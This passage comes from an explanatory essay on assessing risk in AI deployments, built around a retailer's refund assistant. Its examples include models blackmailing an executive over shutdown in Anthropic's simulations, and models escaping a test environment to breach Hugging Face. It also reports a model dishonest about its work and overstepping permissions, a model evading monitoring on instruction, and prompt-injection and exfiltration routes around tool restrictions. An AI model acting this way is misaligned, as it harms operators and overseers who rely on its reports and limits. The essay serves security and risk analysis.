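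Taken literally, the method forbids the refund tool, as Willison and Bista's rule did. In February 2024, nccdavid applied the restriction to any model "in the field's current state of maturity". Models have since become harder to trick, so a designer might now reasonably allow small refunds. The exercise is still an easy way to find permissions that nobody meant to grant.

### Attack-defence trees

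Analysts draw an attack-defence tree to show how an attacker would combine threats, which a list of threats does not show. The attacker's goal is at the top, the steps towards it are underneath, and defences are attached to the steps they hinder. Some branches are alternatives, while others contain several steps, all of which the attacker must complete, sometimes in a fixed order.

Suppose an attacker wants a payment made to someone who is not entitled to it. The attacker could send a malicious email, which must enter the model's context, influence the model and request an amount within the limit. The attacker could also take over a staff account and approve a large refund, or steal the refund tool's access key and call the tool directly. A better model would hinder only the email attack. A daily ceiling inside the refund tool would limit the loss from all three attacks, because they all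 use that tool.

In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) built such trees for a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians. In their design, a coordinating program passes data between a web application, patient records, the model and outside services such as translators. They considered attackers who want to interfere with medical procedures, leak patient records or block access to them.

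Each attack path has preconditions, which give the attacker a foothold, and an execution step that uses that foothold. For prompt injection, Nagaraja and Bahsi list five alternative footholds: a hijacked user account, an infected computer, a dishonest authorised user, a stolen access key and an intercepted connection. They score how easy each step is to exploit by borrowing figures for comparable published flaws from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard severity scale for software. A set of alternatives gets the score of its easiest option, and a path gets the score of its hardest required step. They then add the impact of reaching the goal.

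Thirteen of the 15 paths scored 7.5 out of 10, an intercepted web connection scored 5.9, and a flood of prompts scored 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi then recalculated two of the paths with different defences. Their cost levels run from 1, for a minor configuration change, to 4, for an organisation-wide programme.

| What the designers harden | Prompt injection: score | Cost | Coordination errors: score | Cost |
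|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | – | 7.5 | – |
| Major preconditions only | 6.5 | 3 | 6.5 | 2–4 |
| All preconditions | 5.3 | 2–3 | 5.3 | 3–4 |
| Execution step only | 5.9 | 1–3 | 5.3 | 2–4 |
| Preconditions and execution | 5.3 | 2–4 | 5.3 | 3–4 |

In the prompt injection path, securing one foothold helped little because the attacker could use another. For coordination errors, execution controls alone worked as well as securing every foothold. These controls include a list of permitted tasks, a fixed task order and signed responses from other agents, and ordinary code can enforce all of them.

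In the last row for prompt injection, the designers also require human approval of high-impact actions, but the score stays at 5.3 because the scoring rule counts only the hardest step. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend approval as a fail-safe, but they see the unchanged score as useful because it can help designers avoid adding two controls for the same reduction. If one attack in ten gets past the first barrier and one in ten of those gets past the second, only one in a hundred succeeds, but their rule doesn't count the second barrier's effect.

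The impact of each goal is also fixed in the scores. If the retailer used this method, lowering the refund limit from $200 to $20 would not change its scores, even though that might be its best option. Stronger logins or secure connections would not stop a malicious email, because the refund assistant accepts email from anyone.

Nagaraja and Bahsi calculated these scores from a design, without attacking a running system. They acknowledge that CVSS cannot directly represent some LLM problems, such as runaway costs, and that two paths with the same score may need different remedies. Their trees are more informative than the scores because they show where several paths pass through the same component.

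### The deployment tuple

Natanzi and Tang describe a deployment as a tuple, which is an ordered list of components:

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H)

M is the model, C the process that builds its context, D the data it can access, T its tools, A its delegated authority and H the human oversight, including incident response. If the retailer rents a newer model, only M changes. If a manager then raises the refund limit, A changes too, and the retailer has a different deployment to assess. The notation is useful mainly because it makes such changes hard to overlook.

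For setting priorities, they propose a second formula:

R = f(E, F, I, D, O)

Risk, R, depends on exposure, the feasibility and impact of an attack, the maturity of the defences, and observability, which is how well the organisation could reconstruct an incident afterwards. D stands for defences here, but it stood for data in the tuple. Natanzi and Tang explain each factor but never specify the function f, so the formula doesn't show how to combine them.

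That omission can change which system a company fixes first. Suppose the refund assistant scores 3 out of 5 for each of exposure, feasibility and impact. A payroll assistant that only staff can message scores 1, 4 and 5, and the two have equally good defences and logs. The payroll assistant is the greater risk if the company adds the scores (10 to 9), but the refund assistant is the greater risk if it multiplies them (27 to 20). The function also doesn't specify whether excellent logs can compensate for weak defences, which seems doubtful when the harm is a leaked medical record.

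Natanzi and Tang also rate seven typical deployments, five of them as "high". Their review questions are a more practical contribution. They cover, for example, which actions are irreversible, whether the person approving an action sees a faithful preview of it, and how the company would remove a poisoned document.

### What a limit is worth

The retailer can compare defences more directly by estimating losses. Suppose it receives 400 hostile emails a month, the model acts on 5% of them, and each success costs $200. The expected monthly loss is:

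400 × 0.05 × $200 = $4,000

A better model that acts on only 1% would reduce this to $800. If the retailer keeps the old model but requires human approval for refunds above $20, and staff catch every bad request, attackers can get at most $20 each time. The expected loss is then 400 × 0.05 × $20, or $400.

The success rate and the size of the loss count equally in this calculation. The case for limiting authority is that the $20 threshold stays where the retailer set it, while the success rate can change overnight. If attackers found a wording that worked half the time, the retailer with the threshold would lose $4,000 a month, while one that had relied on the better model would lose $40,000.

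But approval costs money too. Suppose 1,000 honest refunds a month fall between $20 and $200, and each takes two minutes of staff time at $30 an hour, which adds $1,000 a month. With the old model, the threshold is still worthwhile, because the monthly total is $1,400 with it and $4,000 without it. With the better model, the total is $1,080 with the threshold and $800 without it, so the retailer would be paying extra for protection against a new attack. Even someone who starts from permissions must therefore decide how much authority to allow based partly on how well the model resists attacks.

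The calculation also assumes that approvers make no mistakes. In a study that Anthropic published alongside the auto mode results, 1,053 paid developers each received one clearly dangerous request among their normal approval prompts. Willison reports that only 13.6% refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of those actions. If the retailer's staff did no better than the developers, attackers would keep asking for $200, and the expected loss would be about $3,460 (400 × 0.05 × 0.864 × $200). Refund staff might do better because they can see the order, but the retailer should test this with fake requests. A hard limit in code avoids the problem, but honest customers with larger claims would have to use another channel.

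### Routes that nobody draws

A threat model covers only the routes that its designers think of. Willison describes a safeguard in Anthropic's Claude chat, written as ordinary, predictable code, that let the web tool open only addresses that the user had typed or that a search had returned. This should have stopped an attacker from getting Claude to put private information into a new address. Ayush Paul found that the designers had missed a route, because the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Paul built a site that got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer, one letter at a time, through the links it chose. Anthropic fixed this by removing the tool's ability to follow those links.

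Authority also makes an agent useful. An assistant that cannot issue refunds leaves that work to staff, and a programming agent that cannot run code cannot test what it writes. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, said Lockdown Mode was "not meant for everyone" because it sacrifices some functions. Willison has admitted that he gets enormous value from programming agents with as few restrictions as possible, though he is deeply concerned about the risks. Granting only the permissions a task needs is sound advice, but users still have to decide how large a task to delegate.

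The model's own skill can also affect what a system can reach. In November 2025, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Antigravity's file-reading tools blocked access to a file of passwords and keys, but the Gemini model running in it found a way to read the file through a general command tool. The designers had not applied the restriction to that tool, but a less capable model might not have found this route.

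## The view that risk depends on what the model can do

Anyone who rated Google's Antigravity by its list of permissions would have underestimated what it could reach. People who start an assessment with the model consider such cases typical. In their view, permission to run commands is only as dangerous as the commands someone can think of, so a more capable model can reach more with the same permission.

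### Why ability adds to risk

Suppose the retailer gives a programming agent a login to a test server. With a weak model, the worst likely result is some deleted test data. A model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software might get from the test server into the payroll system, which the retailer never gave the agent access to. How much a model's capability adds to the risk also depends on how open-ended the tool is. The refund tool accepts only an order number and an amount, and its code rejects anything over $200, so even a highly capable model can't use it to pay out more than that at a time.

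Capable models also help attackers. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. Later that year, a Chinese state-sponsored group used AI to carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Neither case shows how much the attackers would have managed without AI. This risk has little to do with the retailer's own assistant, because the retailer would face the same attackers if it switched the assistant off.

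A model may also act against instructions when no attacker is involved. In the summer of 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week later. Nobody had given the models access to Hugging Face, so a diagram of their permissions would not have shown the route.

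The breach is probably the best single argument for starting a risk assessment from what the model can do. Yet much of OpenAI's response restricted what its models could reach. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for code that models write, tighter network controls and fewer standing privileges. The two views lead to many of the same defences, but they differ on how far an assessor can trust a boundary that was tested only against weaker models.

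### Capability, propensity and opportunity

"The model is dangerous" can mean several things. Capability is whether a model can do something when it tries. Propensity is how often it tends to do it. Opportunity is whether this deployment gives it the chance. For harm that a model causes without an attacker, a simple estimate multiplies them:

expected incidents = opportunities × P(it tries) × P(it succeeds if it tries)

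Suppose the retailer receives 300 claims a month for more than $200, which the assistant should pass to staff. The old model tries to split 2% of them into smaller refunds and fails in half of those attempts, which gives three improper payouts a month (300 × 0.02 × 0.5). A new model always succeeds but tries this on only 0.5% of claims, which gives an average of 1.5. The more capable model is safer here because its propensity fell by a factor of four while its success rate only doubled. If its propensity had stayed at 2%, there would have been six improper payouts a month. If the refund tool added up all payments on a claim, neither model would have the opportunity to make improper payouts this way, and both totals would be zero.

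Each factor needs its own kind of evidence. To measure capability, testers give the model as much help as they can, because they want to find its limit, and one clear success proves that it can do the task. To measure propensity, they have to run the model in realistic conditions without intervening and count how often it misbehaves. This is difficult when the behaviour is rare. A model that misbehaves once in 100,000 tasks will probably not misbehave in 1,000 tests, but a company that gives it a million tasks should expect about ten incidents. Opportunity is the easiest to check because it depends mostly on the system's configuration, although Antigravity's designers misjudged what theirs allowed.

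Propensity can also distort measurements of capability, because a model that deliberately does badly in a test will look less able than it is. OpenAI reports in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model could do this undetected when testers told it to evade monitoring. This does not show that Astra underperforms of its own accord, but it does mean that a low capability score is weaker evidence than a high one.

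### The model as an insider

Security departments plan for insiders, people with legitimate access who use it against their employer. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) applied the idea to models. It placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and let them read and send email. In the best-known scenario, the model learns from company email that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that afternoon. Other versions replaced the shutdown with a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction.

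Models from every developer in the study used blackmail or leaked confidential documents in at least some runs. The highest rate in the main blackmail scenario was 96%. The behaviour almost disappeared when there was neither a threat nor a conflict of goals. Instructions forbidding it made it less common but did not stop it.

An obvious objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The researchers closed off most of the harmless ways for the model to pursue its goal and put the compromising email where the model was sure to read it. A program trained to continue text might simply have been completing the story the set-up suggested. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and said it knew of no such behaviour in real deployments.

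In the study's defence, real mailboxes do contain embarrassing secrets and news of cancelled projects, and a company would rather discover a bad reaction in a simulation. Anthropic also sorted the runs of one model, Claude Opus 4, by whether its written reasoning treated the scenario as real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it treated the scenario as real and in 6.5% of those where it described the scenario as a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was only playing along with an obvious fiction, but it is weaker than it looks because a model's account of its own reasoning can be inaccurate.

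The Hugging Face breach has since made it harder to dismiss all misconduct by models as a product of artificial scenarios, though breaking into a company is a different act from blackmail. The retailer still cannot use the rates in the Anthropic study to estimate how often its assistant would act against it, because they measure propensity under pressure that the researchers designed to be extreme.

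The insider comparison is more useful for choosing defences. Companies can require two signatures on a large payment, keep logs and cancel access quickly without knowing an employee's motives. The comparison fails in one respect, because employees differ in character while thousands of companies may rent the same model. If that model has a bad tendency, every copy has it, and a safeguard that uses a second copy to check the first may fail for the same reason.

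### From test results to a rating

Developers of the most capable models publish frameworks that tie decisions to test results. A developer picks kinds of severe harm, sets the threshold of ability at which each becomes a serious concern, and tests its models against those thresholds. If a model crosses a threshold, the developer must add specified safeguards before going further.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two such levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At "Critical", the company also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. An internal group of OpenAI leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. OpenAI has since published a separate document on its duties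 under Californian and European law, but says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation.

For cyberattacks, a model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical. It can find and exploit zero-days of every severity (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal.

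Other developers set different thresholds, as Jackson and colleagues showed when they compared the frameworks in January 2026. Amazon's threshold concerns how much a model would help a moderately skilled person. The start-up Magic includes a tenfold cut in the cost for an expert to discover zero-days. Meta starts from outcomes, such as the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy describes the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", but Jackson and colleagues found no graded risk level attached to it. They note that another Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, does divide AI-enabled attacks into tiers. A retailer choosing between suppliers therefore cannot compare their ratings directly, because a model might cross one company's threshold but not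 another's.

A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called the High cyber threshold vague and noted that AI might help human attackers enormously before it automates their work. Jackson and colleagues object that many thresholds rest only on capability tests or narrow scenarios, with little connection to evidence about actual attacks. The ratings also don't measure the risk of a particular deployment. A Critical rating describes what a model can do with the right tools, but the retailer's assistant has only a refund tool and a customer database.

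### Two Astra models

OpenAI first applied its Critical rating in 2026. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. Without waiting for proof, it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. On 18 August, OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

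Further tests confirmed the rating, and OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The rating, OpenAI's highest for cyber capability, determined how much protection the company had to add but did not stop the release. Although GPT-6 Astra was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, its measured propensity for misconduct was lower. OpenAI reported about half as many flags for more serious misconduct in a simulation of over 54,000 internal programming tasks.

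On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to release the model in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026).

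Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, a Wall Street Journal article, that the model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without human help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the newspaper that the model had regressed in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

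Both are failures of propensity. OpenAI had just released a model with its top cyber rating, so high capability alone evidently did not prevent release. Under a framework that measured only capability, OpenAI could easily have released GPT-6.1 with the same safeguards as GPT-6. OpenAI had already said in August that it needed an approach that went beyond the current Preparedness Framework. On the day it shelved the model, it also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document the case for safety before continuing any large training run of this kind.

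The retailer could face both problems if its assistant told a customer that it had issued a refund when it had not, or sent an address to an outside parcel-tracking service without approval. Limits on network access would prevent the assistant from sending the address. No limit on permissions would prevent the false statement, but the retailer could catch it by comparing the assistant's replies with the payment log.

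### Estimating how much AI adds

A rating such as High or Critical does not quantify expected harm, so it cannot show how much a safeguard reduces it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify this harm. They modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and estimated the annual economic damage from each with and without AI. They call the increase uplift.

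Each model has the same basic structure:

annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × P(success) × damage per success

Murray and colleagues estimate an attack's chance of success by breaking it into its essential steps, using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional hacking methods. They then multiply the probabilities of completing each step, given success at the one before, because an attacker has to complete them all.

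Here is an example with invented figures. Fifty criminal groups each make 20 ransomware attempts a year on small retailers. They get into the network in 20% of attempts, spread through it in 50% of those cases, and encrypt the files in 80% of those. That gives an 8% chance of success (0.2 × 0.5 × 0.8). If each success causes $100,000 of damage, 1,000 attempts cause $8 million of damage. Now suppose that with AI there are 60 groups making 25 attempts each, and the first two steps succeed 30% and 60% of the time. The chance of success rises to 14.4% (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.8), and 1,500 attempts cause $21.6 million of damage.

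Murray and colleagues distinguish the kinds of uplift that make up such an increase. Volume uplift is the increase in the number of attacks that criminals can launch. As a ratio of the factors above, it is:

volume uplift = (attackers × attempts each, with AI) ÷ (attackers × attempts each, without AI)

In the example, the number of attempts rises by a factor of 1,500 ÷ 1,000, or 1.5. Efficacy uplift, the increase in the chance of success, is 14.4 ÷ 8, or 1.8. Multiplying the two gives the whole 2.7-fold rise in damage. Separating them matters because they call for different defences. A retailer facing more attempts of the same quality needs cheap automatic filtering, while one facing better attempts may need to rebuild whatever those attempts get through. AI can also let the same criminals take on larger or better-defended victims, which is called target uplift.

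The baseline comes from past incidents, official statistics and expert review, mostly from years when attackers got little help from AI. Estimating the effect of AI is harder. Murray and colleagues showed cybersecurity experts a series of benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and asked, in effect, how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks up to that level. One benchmark has 40 hacking-competition puzzles and another has 40 real vulnerabilities. The experts gave a best guess and a plausible range, discussed their reasons at a workshop, then estimated again. A computer drew thousands of values from these ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

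The best AI of autumn 2025 increased the estimated harm in seven of the nine scenarios. No single factor dominated, as AI raised both the number and the quality of attacks and did not consistently favor amateurs or experts.

The result depends on the beliefs of a few experts. Murray and colleagues approached 43, but only nine took part, and they estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. To cover more scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. Both groups estimated the ransomware scenario, and the human experts predicted much larger increases in harm than the simulated ones, in some cases more than ten times as large. Some answers were also odd. One expert's figure for AI-assisted attacks was a third of the figure without AI, and another expert gave the same estimate however hard the benchmark task was.

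The link between solving benchmark puzzles and committing crimes is itself a guess. Neither benchmark measures whether a model can deceive a person, though several of the modelled attacks begin with deception. Such errors grow when the estimates are multiplied together. If the estimates for the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage are each 50% too high, the total is about five times the true value (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1). Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, and present them as a way for experts to pinpoint their disagreements.

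Even a much better estimate would describe attackers across a whole industry. To apply that estimate to its own systems, the retailer would have to replace the average chance of success with one that reflects its software, staff and backups, and the average damage with a figure based on what an intruder could take.

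## The view that a model's reputation distorts the estimate

Murray and colleagues had to rely on what a few experts believed about AI. A manager who fills in a risk form for the refund assistant relies on similar beliefs, with less help. Some critics think such beliefs come mostly from a model's reputation, which they attribute to launch publicity, press coverage and perhaps one impressive session with a chatbot. They argue that assessors then treat this reputation as knowledge of the system they are assessing.

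### Where belief enters an assessment

Perceived capability can affect an assessment in four places. This division is a way to locate errors, and no study has shown that assessors' mistakes follow it.

A model's reputation can distort one input to the estimate, the chance that an attack works. With 400 hostile emails a month, a 5% success rate and a $200 loss per successful attack, the retailer's expected monthly loss was $4,000. A manager who hasn't tested the new model but thinks it is too clever to be fooled might put the success rate at 0.5%, which would lower the estimate to $400.

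Reputation also tends to raise the expected harm. If the manager has also read about models breaking into companies, one bad email may seem likely to cost $2,000, even though the refund tool rejects anything over $200. The estimate is then 400 × 0.005 × $2,000, which is $4,000 again. The total is right because the probability is ten times too low and the harm is ten times too high. The retailer may well spend its budget on containing a runaway model when its actual problem is a small fraud that works one time in twenty.

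Assessors can also treat the model as its own safeguard and count its caution twice. Suppose the 5% came from a test in which the model was already free to refuse. A manager who is sure that the model would notice four out of five of the remaining attacks cuts the rate to 1% and the loss to $800, even though the 5% already reflects the model's refusals. The same belief might persuade the manager to drop human approval, which would raise the real loss while the estimate went down.

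A model's reputation also influences which risks a team examines. A team with five days might spend four on whether the assistant would blackmail an executive, one on the refund policy, and none on the customer-record lookup. A risk that nobody examines usually gets no entry in the assessment, which has the same effect as an estimate of zero.

An assessor who looks down on the model tends to make the opposite errors.

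| Where belief enters | An assessor in awe of the model | An assessor who dismisses it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attack works | Too low: it seems too clever to be fooled | Too high: any trick seems likely to work |
| Harm if it works | Too high: it seems able to do anything | Too low: it only writes text |
| Credit as a safeguard | Too much, so the risk looks too low | Too little, so the risk looks too high |
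| What to examine | Dramatic scenarios, at the expense of ordinary flaws | Familiar software flaws, at the expense of new abilities |

### Dread, liking and inattention

The psychology behind this view is described in Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987), which reports how people rated hazards on qualities such as newness and controllability. The ratings fell largely along two dimensions. "Dread risk" combines a feeling of dread with lack of control, catastrophic potential, deadly consequences and an unfair spread of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" covers hazards that seem new, hard to observe, poorly understood and slow to show their effects.

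Dread had the most influence on the public's risk judgments. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people judged it and the more regulation they wanted, while experts' judgments followed expected deaths more closely. When asked to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk, members of the League of Women Voters and college students ranked nuclear power first, while experts ranked it twentieth.

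Language models are new and hard to inspect, and talk of AI catastrophe makes people dread them. People could feel some of that dread about a refund assistant because other models hack companies, while a leaked home address seems minor because data leaks are familiar. Slovic did not regard the public's view as simply mistaken, though. People may reasonably care about control and fairness, which a count of deaths leaves out.

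Liking a technology, by contrast, can make it seem less risky. Finucane, Alhakami, Slovic and Johnson (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argued that people rely on an overall good or bad feeling about a technology when they judge its risks and benefits. They found that telling people a technology had large benefits tended to lower their estimate of its risks, although the information didn't mention risk. Time pressure strengthened the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit. A manager who has just watched the assistant clear a week's backlog in an hour might therefore judge it safer, without learning anything about how it handles a hostile email.

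These theories predict that dread makes an estimate too high and liking makes it too low. Anyone who uses them to explain assessors' errors has to specify beforehand which feeling will have the larger effect, or the theories will fit every result.

Automation complacency is the tendency to monitor an automated system too little once it is in use. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found complacency in both experts and novices when they are busy with other tasks. Simple practice does not cure it. People also miss problems that a decision aid fails to flag, or follow its advice when the advice is wrong. Complacency can develop even if the system has no reputation for being capable. If 199 of every 200 draft refunds are correct, the staff member approving them learns from experience that checking is a waste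 of time.

Marketing can add to the effect. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) discusses XBOW, an AI tool that reached the top of a leaderboard for finding software flaws. Its makers said it was fully autonomous and needed no human input, but their security team reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches worries that companies that believe such labels will cut human oversight just when they need it. The mismatch between XBOW's label and its practice is well documented, but the harm to buyers is a prediction by someone developing a competing tool.

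A model's own prose can also raise its reputation. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for perceiving a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. People may do this even when they know the text comes from a computer. *A Taxonomy of Linguistic Expressions That Contribute To Anthropomorphism of Language Technologies* (DeVrio, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) identifies 19 kinds of human-like expression in 395 cases of chatbot output, but does not test how they affect users. In the retailer's case, a draft that opens with "I've carefully checked your order" suggests that the software looked up the order, whether or not it did.

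### The critics of mystique

Mystique is an impression that a model has powers nobody can explain or examine in ordinary terms. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) described it before ChatGPT existed. The paper is about deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on data and also underlies language models. It defines enchanted determinism as a way of talking that presents deep learning systems as magical and beyond current science, yet able to read people's identities and characters with great accuracy. Campolo and Crawford do not reduce this to marketing, because leading researchers talk this way as well as journalists. Such talk flourishes when systems succeed, at least by their builders' own measures.

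Adversarial examples show how their argument applies to security. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could not see the change, and an image classifier then labelled it a gibbon with high confidence. The classifier's accuracy on ordinary inputs was no guide to how it would respond to an input designed to defeat it. Similarly, an assistant may handle thousands of honest emails well and still fail on a few dishonest ones.

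Campolo and Crawford also think that mystique protects builders from blame, since they can claim they could not have known. Williams's *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) adds that critics who repeat developers' grandiose claims help developers present themselves as having built something powerful that they cannot control. If the retailer lost $50,000 in a weekend, a manager could blame the mysterious behaviour of AI, but noticing that the refund tool has no daily limit does not require understanding the model's internal workings.

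*Enchanted Determinism* uses quotations and case studies as evidence. These show that people talk about AI as magic, but not that assessors who hear such talk miss more flaws. The paper itself says that the discourse "can create a blindness to forms of risk".

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, is more concerned with the critics. Vinsel's term "criti-hype" refers to criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about what a technology can do but presents them as a threat. The term is the subject of Vice's 2023 podcast *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*. *Start Where the Pain Is*, Critical Studies of Education & Technology's summary of a 2024 piece by Vinsel, says that researchers who deplore present harms often choose to study the latest hyped technology before it has hurt anyone. An assessor who spends four days on blackmail makes a similar choice.

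In *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI* (*MIT Sloan Management Review*, 2023), Vinsel advised businesses to concentrate on the present because forecasters have such a poor record with new technology. Many firms now use language models every day, so following that advice means paying attention to them. A supplier that calls its model dangerous may be right even if it is also advertising, and Vinsel's advice gives no reason to think such a warning is false.

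*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed societies while people and institutions stayed in charge. It rejects the picture of AI as a separate species that will determine its own future. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), explains that risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it, and that many limits on a system's power are, and should be, outside the system. An assessor who accepts this will look first at permissions, supervision and recovery plans.

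The breach of Hugging Face complicates the claim about deployment, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running a model with tools and a route to the internet is already deployment. That seems fair, but it means a developer's laboratory needs the same scrutiny as a shop's mailbox.

They have since adjusted their position. The 2025 guide applied the framework even to AI that improves its own design. In July 2026, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, and that such self-improvement could cause one. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think that human and organisational change will determine how fast AI has effects. Like Vinsel, they observe that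 some of the industry's fiercest critics share its belief that the technology is unstoppable.

### The charge of underestimation

Other writers think the more dangerous mistake is to dismiss models. Freddie deBoer's *The Rage of the AI Guy* describes them as returning strings "deemed algorithmically likely to satisfy written prompts". This is roughly how they work, and people need to know it to understand prompt injection. But it doesn't limit what the strings can do, since a sequence of commands that opens a locked server is also a string likely to satisfy a prompt.

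An explanation meant to demystify a system can also be wrong. Campolo and Crawford explain the success of AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, as pattern analysis of "every possible move". Go has far too many possible games for a program to examine them all. AlphaGo used neural networks, trained partly through self-play, to pick out the few lines of play worth examining. Someone who believed it searched exhaustively would expect such a program to fail wherever exhaustive search is impossible, and would badly underestimate it.

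Low opinions of models also go out of date. In *I think AI is a normal technology*, Belshaw discusses a post in which Mike Caulfield asked several models to explain an obscure joke in a tattoo. The newest did far better than those of a year earlier, and Belshaw concluded that criticism of AI's abilities is sometimes painfully out of date. Belshaw accepts the "normal" label, so people can consider AI a normal technology without thinking models are weak.

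Security tools have changed just as fast. In June 2025, Mayoral-Vilches classed fully autonomous hacking as an aspiration that might remain theoretical. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a Critical rating for cyberattacks. A company still relying on the 2025 classification would underestimate what an intruder, or its own programming agent, could do.

It is hard to name a lasting limit on AI's abilities, as two predictions by Narayanan and Kapoor show. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* (2026), a reply on LessWrong, argues that events have already refuted both predictions.

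That goes a little too far. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, so the bots have not surpassed the professionals. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations, but giving to charity isn't obviously against the donor's interests. Still, the professional forecasters' lead over the bots fell from 20 points per question in spring 2025 to 0.26 in summer 2026. An assessor who measured the gap correctly in 2025 and never repeated the test would have been badly wrong a year later.

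AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects to the priorities that follow from the "normal" view. It disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment, which would mean that outside restraints can make a model safe whatever its own tendencies. It also disputes that some risks can be labeled "speculative" and left for later. In an assessment, risks labeled this way go unexamined. Before Google's Antigravity read a file that its designers had tried to protect, an assessor could easily have called that risk speculative.

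Part of the charge follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's current views. With Bommasani, they describe rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify and much slower progress on open-ended ones. Breaking into a computer is usually easy to verify, because the attacker either gets in or doesn't. By their reasoning, assessors should expect hacking ability to grow quickly, even if AI changes the rest of the economy slowly.

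### What each side would have to show

Critics who say that a model's reputation distorts risk estimates need to show that assessments change when only the reputation does. Researchers could give professional assessors the same design, permissions and test results, and vary only what they tell them about the model. Before the experiment, the critics should predict which way the ratings will move. They would also need an independent measure of the risk, because reputation can be informative. If a well-regarded model is harder to trick, an assessor who hears its name and slightly lowers the estimated success rate of attacks has made a reasonable inference. The shift also has to be large enough to alter a decision, such as whether to raise the refund limit.

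Those who fear underestimation need evidence from assessments written before the outcome was known. They would have to show that assessors who called models mere text predictors missed more abilities than their colleagues did, because everyone finds fast-changing abilities hard to forecast. The missed abilities must also have mattered in the systems under assessment. Hacking skill, for example, matters in an agent that can run commands but hardly matters in the refund assistant.

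The retailer could try a small version of the first test by asking two colleagues to rate the refund assistant separately, telling only one of them which model it uses. Two people are too few to prove anything about assessors in general. But if one put the success rate at 0.5% and the other at 5%, the retailer would know to measure that rate.

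## Can the severity of a flaw be scored?

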